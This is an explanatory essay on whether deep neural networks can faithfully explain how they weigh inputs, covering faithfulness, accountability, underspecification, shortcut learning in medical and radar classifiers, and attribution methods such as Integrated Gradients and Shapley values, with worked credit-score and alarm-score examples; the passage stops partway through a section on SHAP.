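# Can deep networks explain how they weigh evidence, and who is accountable when they inform lethal and other high-stakes decisions?

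## What does it mean for a network to weigh a feature, and for an explanation to be faithful?

Explainability is the study of how to describe, in terms people can follow, why a computer model produced a particular output. This is hardest for deep neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through many layers of arithmetic and are trained on data instead of programmed rule by rule. Lenders use such networks to score borrowers, hospitals use them to advise doctors, and armed forces use them to rank targets. Anyone who later has to justify the decision to a court, a patient or a superior officer usually cannot say how the network weighed the facts. Military researchers led much of the early work, and Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, credits much of the field's visibility to projects at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

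### A score that anyone can read

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with this formula:

S = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years employed

Income, debt and years employed are features, the pieces of information that a model takes as input. For an applicant with the values (4, 3, 2), the features contribute 8, −9 and 2, so S = 1. Anyone can read off the feature weighting, which is how much and in which direction each feature influences this output. Debt had the largest influence, and income almost cancelled it. A loan officer can also work out a counterfactual, a statement of what the output would have been if an input had been different. With a debt of 2 instead of 3, the score would have been 4.

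Even in a model this simple, a feature's contribution depends on what the input is compared with. Income contributes 8 when the applicant is compared with someone who earns nothing. Compared with a typical applicant whose income is 5, it contributes 2 × (4 − 5) = −2, so the same salary counts against the borrower. Researchers call the reference input, or group of inputs, the baseline, and a claim such as "income helped" has no definite meaning without one. The score that an explanation method gives a feature for its part in one output is called an attribution.

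The multipliers 2, −3 and 1 are the model's parameters, the numbers that training or a designer can adjust. In this formula, a parameter is almost a feature weighting, since one more unit of debt lowers every applicant's score by exactly 3 points. Parameters in a neural network don't correspond to feature weightings this closely.

### From the formula to a network

A neural network is made of many small formulas, called units, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. Each layer's results go to the next layer, and the last layer gives the output. A deep network has many layers.

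A program, rather than a person, sets the network's parameters. It starts from arbitrary values, runs examples with known answers through the network, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, and measures how far the outputs are from those answers. It then calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting parameters give accurate outputs, but the process never produces a list of how much income or debt should count.

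Engineers usually call the parameters "weights", which invites the mistake of reading them as feature weightings. A network with only two inner units, h₁ and h₂, is enough to show the difference:

h₁ = max(0, income − debt)

h₂ = max(0, debt − 2 × years employed)

S = 2 × h₁ − 3 × h₂

The applicant with the values (4, 3, 2) now scores 2. Another applicant, with the same income and debt but one year of employment instead of two, scores −1. One more unit of each feature would change their scores as follows:

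| One more unit of | Applicant with two years' employment | Applicant with one year's employment |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +2 | +2 |
| Debt | −2 | −5 |
| Years employed | 0 | +3 |

The network applies the same parameters to both applicants, yet an extra year of work adds nothing to one applicant's score and 3 points to the other's. No parameter equals −5 either. Debt has that effect for the applicant with one year's employment because h₁ and h₂ are both active, and debt affects the score through each. To say that a network weighs a feature is therefore to make a causal claim that implies no deliberation: changing the feature would change the output by a certain amount, given the values of all the other features.

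A patient reader can trace every route through a network with two inner units. But Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that real networks have millions and sometimes billions of parameters, which makes tracing a prediction back to the data "functionally impossible".

### What an explanation should contain

People may want an explanation of a whole system or of a single decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) compares explaining a system to explaining how to bake a cake, which means giving the rules without mentioning any particular cake. Explaining a decision means giving the reasons for one outcome. The formula for the three-term credit score explains both the system and each decision. For the two-unit network, a summary of the whole model such as "debt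 lowers the score" is correct, but it doesn't tell the applicant with one year's employment why debt lowers their score so much.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that an observer should be able to tell from an explanation how far a given input determined or influenced the output. In practice, this means answering at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The third question applies to the two applicants above, whose outcomes differed because of the missing year of work.

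An explanation can have the right kind of content and still be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two properties that researchers had often conflated. A faithful explanation correctly describes what caused the model's output, while a plausible one is convincing to people. If a lender's software attributes a rejection to the applicant's short work history when the network actually responded to their postcode, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible result in that case, because it can have legal consequences.

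Researchers also cannot find out whether an explanation is faithful by asking people, since anyone able to judge would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better, although the highlights describe nothing that happened inside the model. In the University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls this kind of practical help "utility" and treats it as a third measure of quality, alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

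Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. That seems right as a research programme, but it suits some users better than others. A bank auditing ten thousand loans can use a method that is usually correct. But a refused applicant, or a commander looking at one proposed target, needs to know whether this explanation is correct, and the method's average faithfulness in other cases is only indirect evidence of that.

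Most explanations of neural networks are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after training. Sun notes that these procedures are attractive because developers can apply them broadly without changing or retraining the model. Some score the importance of each word in the input, while others write a rationale in ordinary sentences. Rationales from a procedure trained on human-written explanations will tend to sound right, but they are not guaranteed to match how the model reached its output.

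The alternative is a readable model, such as the three-term score, whose calculation is simple enough for a person to follow directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for building such models because their explanations should be more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that a model is readable needs checking like any other. Researchers had treated attention, a component that assigns a numerical emphasis to each word of a text, as inherently readable until later studies cast doubt on whether the emphasis matched the words that drove the output. This objection doesn't apply to the three-term score because its formula is the entire calculation, whereas an attention score is one readable number inside a much larger calculation that nobody can read.

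### Three sources of opacity

Sullivan, drawing on earlier work in computer science, separates three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and a mismatch between the computation and human understanding. The first two can arise without a neural network. Even the three-term score is opaque to an applicant if the lender keeps the formula secret or publishes it as computer code the applicant cannot read. Disclosure ends the secrecy, and an expert adviser makes up for the missing expertise. Neither helps with the mismatch, which remains even when a network's own designers can see every parameter. Sullivan expects military systems to suffer from all three because armed forces will classify the details, few outsiders could interpret them, and the calculations do not resemble human reasoning.

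Scholars disagree about how much the mismatch matters. Wood allows that some systems merely contain too many connected parts for anyone to work through, while others may pose a genuine barrier to understanding. Doshi-Velez and colleagues reject the picture of AI as an indecipherable black box, at least for legal purposes. A legal explanation mostly has to show whether and how certain inputs affected an outcome, and they judge that AI systems can generally provide this, sometimes at considerable expense. The two-unit network supports their view. A clerk who has never seen its formulas can type in a higher debt, run the program again and watch the score fall by 5. The clerk can therefore experiment on the inputs even though the mismatch rules out reading the calculation. But each experiment answers one question about one case, and a real network may have thousands of features whose effects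 depend on one another. It is much harder to say whether such experiments can add up to a faithful account of the whole weighting.

### What accountability requires

Bovens gives the standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. It is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a bank and its regulator, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi add that the scrutiny has to come from outside, since "to be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all". Accountability differs in this way from moral responsibility, which a person can feel in private.

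The actor may be a company or a state, and it may be accountable without being morally at fault. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer pays for the injury a defective product causes, however carefully it acted and whatever its reasons. With AI, the duty falls on the designers, developers and deployers. Novelli and colleagues compare opaque systems to the older problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can pinpoint individual responsibility. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no one meets the usual conditions for blame.

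The actor in this definition has to explain its own conduct, and that is a different thing from explaining a network's computation. A bank can give a full account of how it chose, tested and supervised a model and still be unable to say why the model turned down one applicant. An explanation of the output is supposed to help at four points:

- Checking before a decision. A loan officer who sees that debt contributed −9 can look at the file and discover that a clerk entered the same loan twice.
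- Contesting a decision afterwards. The applicant, or a court, can ask whether the lender relied on a forbidden factor such as race.
- Assigning blame. The explanation helps to separate the clerk's typing error from a developer's bad model or an officer's failure to look.
- Preventing a repeat. The developer learns what to repair.

An unfaithful explanation undermines each of these uses. The officer checks the wrong entry, the applicant disputes a factor that played no part, and the developer tries to fix something that was working. Explanations also take time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that new doctors must explain their decisions to senior colleagues while experienced doctors need not, because the risk of error falls as the value of the doctor's time rises. Explanations may also not serve all four uses equally. Wood argues that in the military they mainly help the engineers who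 design and repair a system, and that soldiers in the field gain more from being able to predict how it will behave.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends or summarises for a person who formally decides. Credit-scoring software is one if a loan officer makes the final decision. According to Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), such software can filter and flag intelligence, forecast enemy movements or recommend an action throughout the targeting process, from setting objectives to assessing an attack.

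An autonomous weapon system acts only in the phase when force is used. A US Department of Defense directive, quoted in Sari (2026), defines it as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems in September 2026. In a United Nations transcript of the talks, the chair stresses that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. An earlier draft of the text, which the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed, listed explainability among the requirements for such weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments at a November conference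 put off deciding whether any future rules will be binding.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier can fire at once, whereas if a decision-support system makes the same mistake, people die only if someone acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this difference can become less clear in practice, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can lead the person in charge to passively approve whatever the software recommends.

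Autonomy is also a poor guide to opacity. Some definitions of autonomous weapons include landmines, and Wood notes that many autonomous weapons in service contain little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile follows the radio signature of a radar station, so its crew can state exactly why it homed in on a given target. An officer using a neural network's ranking of suspects may be unable to state exactly why a suspect was ranked highly, even though the officer gives the order.

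## Why can a trained network not simply report how it weighted its inputs?

A network's developers can print every parameter and every unit's output, but the printout doesn't list how much each feature counted. A program can't always work out such a list from the printout, because some calculations have no single correct list.

### Inputs that act together

A model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, outputs 6 at (3, 2). Setting x₁ to zero removes the whole output, so by that test x₁ accounts for all 6. But setting x₂ to zero does the same, so together the two inputs would account for 12, twice the output. Starting from (0, 0) and changing the inputs to their actual values one at a time doesn't solve the problem. The first change adds nothing and the second adds 6, whichever input comes first, so the credit each input gets depends on the order.

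This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A lender's network might behave this way if a high income helped only applicants with a permanent contract. Formulas can divide credit for the 6, but somebody has to choose the convention they follow. Counterfactuals are still well defined. If x₁ had been 4, the output would have been 8.

### Inputs that carry the same information

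Suppose a lender records each applicant's salary twice, once from the application form (x₁) and once from a bank statement (x₂), and the two figures agree for every past borrower. If the correct output is the salary, the models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 all fit the past data perfectly, but they weight the two inputs 1:0, 0:1 and 1:1. Their outputs differ only when the figures disagree. For an applicant with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, the models output 4, 0 and 2.

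The final weights in the lender's model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, depend on their starting values. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, training changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays the same. Training ends when the weights add up to 1.

| Starting values (w₁, w₂) | Values after training | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | x₁ |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | x₂ |
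| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |

Developers usually start neural networks from random values, so chance can determine part of the weighting. Each trained model still has a definite weighting, which anyone can find here by entering (4, 0). But no past borrower had values like these, so the experiment tests the model on a kind of input for which training never corrected its output. A lender who finds that the weighting is 1:0 also cannot explain why it isn't 0:1.

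In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data, the examples developers set aside for testing. In one experiment they produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. When scoring how similar two sentences are, all the versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90.

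The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The difference between the two scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the real share of women in each profession in some versions, but only 0.3 in others. Accuracy on the main task poorly predicted which versions had the stronger correlation, so a developer could not have learned from the usual test how heavily a version weighted gender.

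The same study also tested networks that predict acute kidney injury from patient records, a task closer to a high-stakes decision. The records include the time of each blood test. Doctors order tests at unusual hours for patients who worry them, so the time can reveal a doctor's suspicion rather than anything about the kidneys. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed the less relevant tests, two networks that differed only in their seed reacted very differently. Most of the decisions that flipped did so in only one of the two. In a preliminary result, a network trained without the time stamp performed just as well on the ordinary test. Developers who know about an unwanted cue can sometimes remove it without losing accuracy.

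### The Rashomon set

Statisticians call a set of roughly equally good models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) defines it as all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin ε of the best one's. The paper also proposes a conflict ratio for each person, the share of models in the set that give the minority decision. If 120 of 200 models would approve a loan and 80 would refuse it, the applicant's conflict ratio is 80/200 = 0.4. The maximum is 0.5, when the models split evenly.

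In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 copies, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests detected no difference in accuracy among the copies, except for two networks. The share of images on which at least one of the 50 copies disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

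The 50% figure could be too high or too low. It could be too high because it counts any case on which even one of 50 models disagrees, and some of these "equally valid" models may be worse than others. The ultrasound test set had only 156 images, too few to show that one copy was better than another even when their accuracies differed by several points. The figure could be too low because changing only the last layer's starting values probably misses many alternatives. Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the outcome was random in half of the cases. Models trained on the same sample tended to agree even on those cases, whereas 200 models trained on different resamples came close to the true level of conflict.

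When equally accurate models disagree, a decision based on one of them is hard to justify. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan that one model denies and an equally accurate one would approve, and calls this a "crisis of justifiability", quoting Black, Raghavan and Barocas. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first model would identify only the features that led to the refusal, not the lender's reason for using that model instead of the other.

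Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several networks and passing any case on which they disagree to a human expert. This usually made the remaining predictions more stable and more accurate. The method could not catch errors that all the networks shared, and the researchers saw such errors in the chest X-rays.

### One feature, many routes

In the two-unit credit network, debt affects the score through both h₁ and h₂, and h₁ responds to income as well as debt. Large networks repeat this pattern across many more units. If a network has ten layers of 1,000 units, and every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, each feature reaches the output by 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, routes. The effect of debt is spread across these routes, and many of the units along them also carry the effects of other features. Researchers disagree about how far individual units can be understood, but even if every unit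 were labelled, someone would still have to combine the effects across the routes.

A computer can do this quickly for a very small change in one feature, and training depends on such calculations. But the result holds only while the same units stay active. For the applicant with the values (4, 3, 1), a fourth unit of debt lowers the score by 5. A fifth lowers it by only 3, because h₁ reaches zero when debt equals income and can fall no further. A report that each extra unit of debt lowers this applicant's score by 5 points would stop being correct once the applicant borrowed one more unit.

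### What training rewards

Training compares the network's outputs with known answers and does not measure how the network weighed debt. A developer could add a second output that names the main factor in each decision, but training it properly would require examples labeled with the true main factor, and nobody has them. Lenders have the reasons loan officers wrote down, but a network trained on those would learn to predict what officers write rather than what produced its own score.

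Ordinary testing has the same limitation because, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, it checks only performance on held-out data. If a medically sound model and a model that uses an accidental cue score equally well, the training procedure may return either one.

### Shortcut learning

Researchers call an accidental cue of this kind a shortcut. They also speak of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to rely on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

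*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a deep network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier, on a public set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. Heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to each output highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network. For the older model, they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. The researchers confirmed the tag's influence by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag sharply weakened the older model's "horse" output, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse".

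Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output, but the network used a different shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the software filled in the borders, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The network used the padding to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand, and found it only with an automated method that groups similar heatmaps.

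DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found shortcuts when they rebuilt the kind of network that several teams had reported as highly accurate at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their preprint, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared in a journal the following year. The 112,120 negative examples came from a single American hospital centre, while the 408 positive ones came from figures in scientific publications and from websites. Any systematic difference between these sources therefore also distinguished the positive examples from the negative ones.

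On X-rays from other hospitals, the network lost half of its predictive performance. Heatmaps often highlighted the lungs, but also the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimate of the odds that the negative image showed COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the estimated odds.

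Testing at a new hospital would have exposed much of this, but perhaps not all. A network can infer a patient's sex from an X-ray at almost any hospital, so if more men than women test positive everywhere, that cue will keep working and the external test won't reveal the problem. Better data can help. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in a popular COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain shortcuts that nobody has tested for.

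### Radar classifiers and background clutter

The military counterpart is vehicle recognition in images of the ground made by synthetic aperture radar. Since the late 1990s researchers have tested it on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and deep networks now score about 99%. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts that other researchers had shown by 2005 that several methods owed their high scores to clutter, the radar reflections from the ground around the vehicle. The clutter differed between vehicle types but was the same in the training and test images. In a 2021 experiment that Shaya cites, removing the clutter cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as masking the vehicle did.

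In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the vehicle, its shadow and the background clutter in each image contributed to the output of eight networks. They replaced these regions with noise in different combinations, then divided the score for the correct vehicle among the three. Clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the score, and in four networks it accounted for more than the vehicle did. The exact percentages depend on the formula used to divide the score and the choice of noise.

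Li and colleagues also measured interactions. In seven of the eight networks, the strongest interaction was between the vehicle and the clutter, which together contributed more than the sum of their separate contributions. Determining how much the vehicle alone counted is therefore difficult for the same reason as dividing the 6 in x₁ × x₂ between x₁ and x₂.

Shaya tested whether newer data had solved the problem. ATRNet-STAR, a much larger set, covers 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. Shaya trained and tested separate networks on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blacked out, and on that square alone:

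| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The 73.3% comes from a network trained on images with no vehicles in them. It shows how much the background clutter reveals about the vehicle type, but a network trained on whole images may use less of that information. The last column is better evidence of what such a network uses. In new scenes, accuracy was 8 points higher without the background, so the network trained on whole images had learned background cues that made it less accurate there. A larger model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images was also more accurate in new scenes when it was given only the vehicle.

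A heatmap may not help an officer catch such errors. In *PAHD*, a project funded by the US Army Research Lab, Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that identifies vehicles, whose type can indicate whether a target is friend or enemy, and shows commanders the pixels that most influenced its answer. It scored 99.2% on MSTAR. They report that correct answers rested mainly on the vehicle and its shadow, while mistakes relied on the background, but they illustrate this with a few images and give no counts. Highlighted background would be a useful warning if this pattern held generally. That is doubtful, because Li and colleagues found that clutter earned a large share of the credit in networks that were nearly always right.

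Shaya also found a shortcut unrelated to the background. In one experiment, the network trained on 30 vehicle types seen from two radar angles and another 10 seen from only one. Tested on those 10 at the angle they lacked, 45 degrees from their nearest training images, it identified 9.0% correctly and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when no vehicle type had training images from that angle. Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to treat the look of the angle as a sign of the 30 familiar types. It identified those 30 correctly 69% of the time, so an analyst would have seen a classifier that seemed to work at that angle, even though it mislabelled most of the other 10.

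## How do attribution methods assign a weight to each input?

An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and returns a score for each feature of that input. These methods produced the heatmaps that exposed the tag on the horse photographs and the markers on the X-rays. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and two of them often give different scores for the same output even when both calculations are correct.

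A network with a single unit is enough to show why:

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure two warning signs in a patient's record, and f is an alarm score. The score stays at zero until x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, then rises with the sum. For a patient with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, f = 2.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | How fast does the output change if this input changes slightly? |
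| Occlusion to zero | 2 | 1 | How far does the output fall if this input alone becomes zero? |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 4/3 | 2/3 | How much of the rise from the baseline is due to this input if all inputs grow together? |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | How much does this input add on average if the inputs switch from the baseline one at a time, in random order? |
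| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | The same questions, for a comparison with (1, 0) |

A doctor who asks which sign mattered more could be told that they mattered equally, or that x₁ mattered two or three times as much. Each answer is correct for the question in its row.

### The gradient

The gradient, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. At (2, 1) the signs add up to 3, well above the threshold, so raising either one by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. Both gradients are therefore 1.

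The two gradients add up to 2, which happens to equal the output. At (3, 1) the output is 3 but the gradients are still 1 and 1, so they are rates of change rather than shares of the output.

A gradient also describes only how the output responds to small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though lowering x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. If a medical alarm scored a symptom this way, a symptom severe enough to push the score to its maximum would get a weight of zero.

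### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one input with a reference value, often zero, and measures how far the output falls:

score of xᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced)

Removing x₁ lowers the output by 2, to max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0. Removing x₂ lowers it by 1, to max(0, 2 + 0 − 1) = 1. These scores add up to 3, more than the full output of 2, because the two inputs interact.

Removing inputs one at a time can also understate their importance. If a model outputs the larger of two inputs and both equal 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both score zero, even though removing both would reduce the output to zero.

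Occlusion is attractive because it requires no access to the model's parameters. With images, researchers cover one patch at a time and record how the output changes, as in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to avoid the problem with flat regions. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

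IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. With the baseline (0, 0), the inputs at α are (2α, α), which add up to 3α. The alarm score starts to rise when 3α exceeds 1, a third of the way along. Both gradients are 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so each averages 2/3. Each input's score is its change from the baseline times its average gradient, which gives 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 for x₁ and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for x₂.

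These scores add up to 2, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness:

sum of the attributions = f(x) − f(x′)

The weights from Integrated Gradients always add up to the difference between the network's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline input, because the method divides each small change in output along the line between the two among the inputs that caused it. Computers approximate the average gradient along this line by calculating the gradient at a series of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the weights within 5% of the correct total, and they advise developers to check the sum and add points if it is off.

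In one test, the researchers applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, with a black image as the baseline. The pixels with large scores clustered on what appeared to be lesions. The edges of the lesions had positive scores and the interiors negative ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the network relied on the boundaries.

### Shapley values

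In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the average amount by which profit rises when that employee joins the others.

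To explain a model, researchers treat features as players. They start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and credit each feature with the change it causes. They then average over all possible orders. The alarm score has two:

| Order | Outputs along the way | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0 |
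| Average | | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With d features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their actual values, minus the baseline output. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

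Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, for every possible v:

- Completeness. The attributions add up to the difference from the baseline.
- Symmetry. Two features that always contribute equally get equal scores.
- Dummy. A feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity. If a model is a weighted sum of other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

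Linearity matters when combining several models' outputs, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes. If a hospital averages two alarm scores, a clinical sign's attribution for the average should be the average of its attributions for the two scores.

The alarm score also shows why the axioms allow only one answer. Alone, x₁ produces 1 and x₂ produces 0, but together they produce 2, which is 1 more than the sum. x₁ gets all of the 1 it produces alone, by the dummy axiom and completeness. The two features share the extra 1 equally, by symmetry. Linearity allows the pieces to be added, giving 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for x₁ and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for x₂. The general proof breaks any v into pieces of this kind.

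Integrated Gradients satisfies versions of the same four axioms and still gives 4/3 and 2/3. Shapley's proof covers players who are either present or absent, whereas a model's inputs can also take values in between. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that infinitely many methods then satisfy all four axioms, and that singling one out takes further conditions. Both methods meet one of these, that changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves its score alone. They differ on another:

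- Shapley values satisfy demand monotonicity. If raising a feature never lowers the output, raising that feature must not lower its score.
- Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs. The patient's values are 2 and 1, so the scores 4/3 and 2/3 are also in the ratio 2:1.

Attribution methods can assign different weights to the same inputs. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with the values 1 and 3 and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed Integrated Gradients, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

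Completeness can also mislead. In the flat example above, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 1, even though a small change in x has no effect on the output when x is 2. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) warn in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for methods that are complete and linear, a positive score does not necessarily mean that raising the feature would raise the output.

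### Choosing the baseline

Now compare the patient with someone whose values are (1, 0) instead of (0, 0). The output at this baseline is also 0, so the difference to divide is still 2. But the signs already add up to 1, so any further increase raises the score. Both gradients are 1 along the whole straight line, and each input increases by 1, so Integrated Gradients assigns 1 to each input. Shapley values agree, because switching either input adds 1 in either order.

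With the same model, patient and output as before, x₁ deserves more credit than the other sign if we compare the patient with someone who has no warning signs, but the two deserve equal credit if we compare the patient with someone who already has a moderate level of x₁.

Zero is a common baseline, but its meaning can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe two equivalent linear models that receive the same man's data, one coding male as 0 and the other as 1. With an all-zero baseline, being male gets a score of 0 in one model and −10 in the other. An average baseline removes this discrepancy, but it describes a person who is half male and half female. In images, black pixels get a score of 0 with a black baseline, even if the network relies on a dark patch.

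A baseline can also suit the person who will read the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender explaining a refusal could choose a baseline that matches the applicant on features they can't change, such as age, so that all the credit goes to the features they can. That helps someone who plans to apply again, but an applicant who suspects age discrimination would see a score of zero for age even if the model relied on it.

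### SHAP and correlated features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). To calculate v(S), SHAP keeps the features in S at their actual values and usually averages the model's output over possible values of the rest, rather than using a single baseline. A feature's score is its contribution to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

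The averaging is necessary because most networks cannot run with an input missing. It can follow either of two rules, and they give different results when features are correlated:

- The marginal rule fills in missing features from randomly chosen cases and ignores the features already known.
- The conditional rule uses only values that are plausible given the known features.

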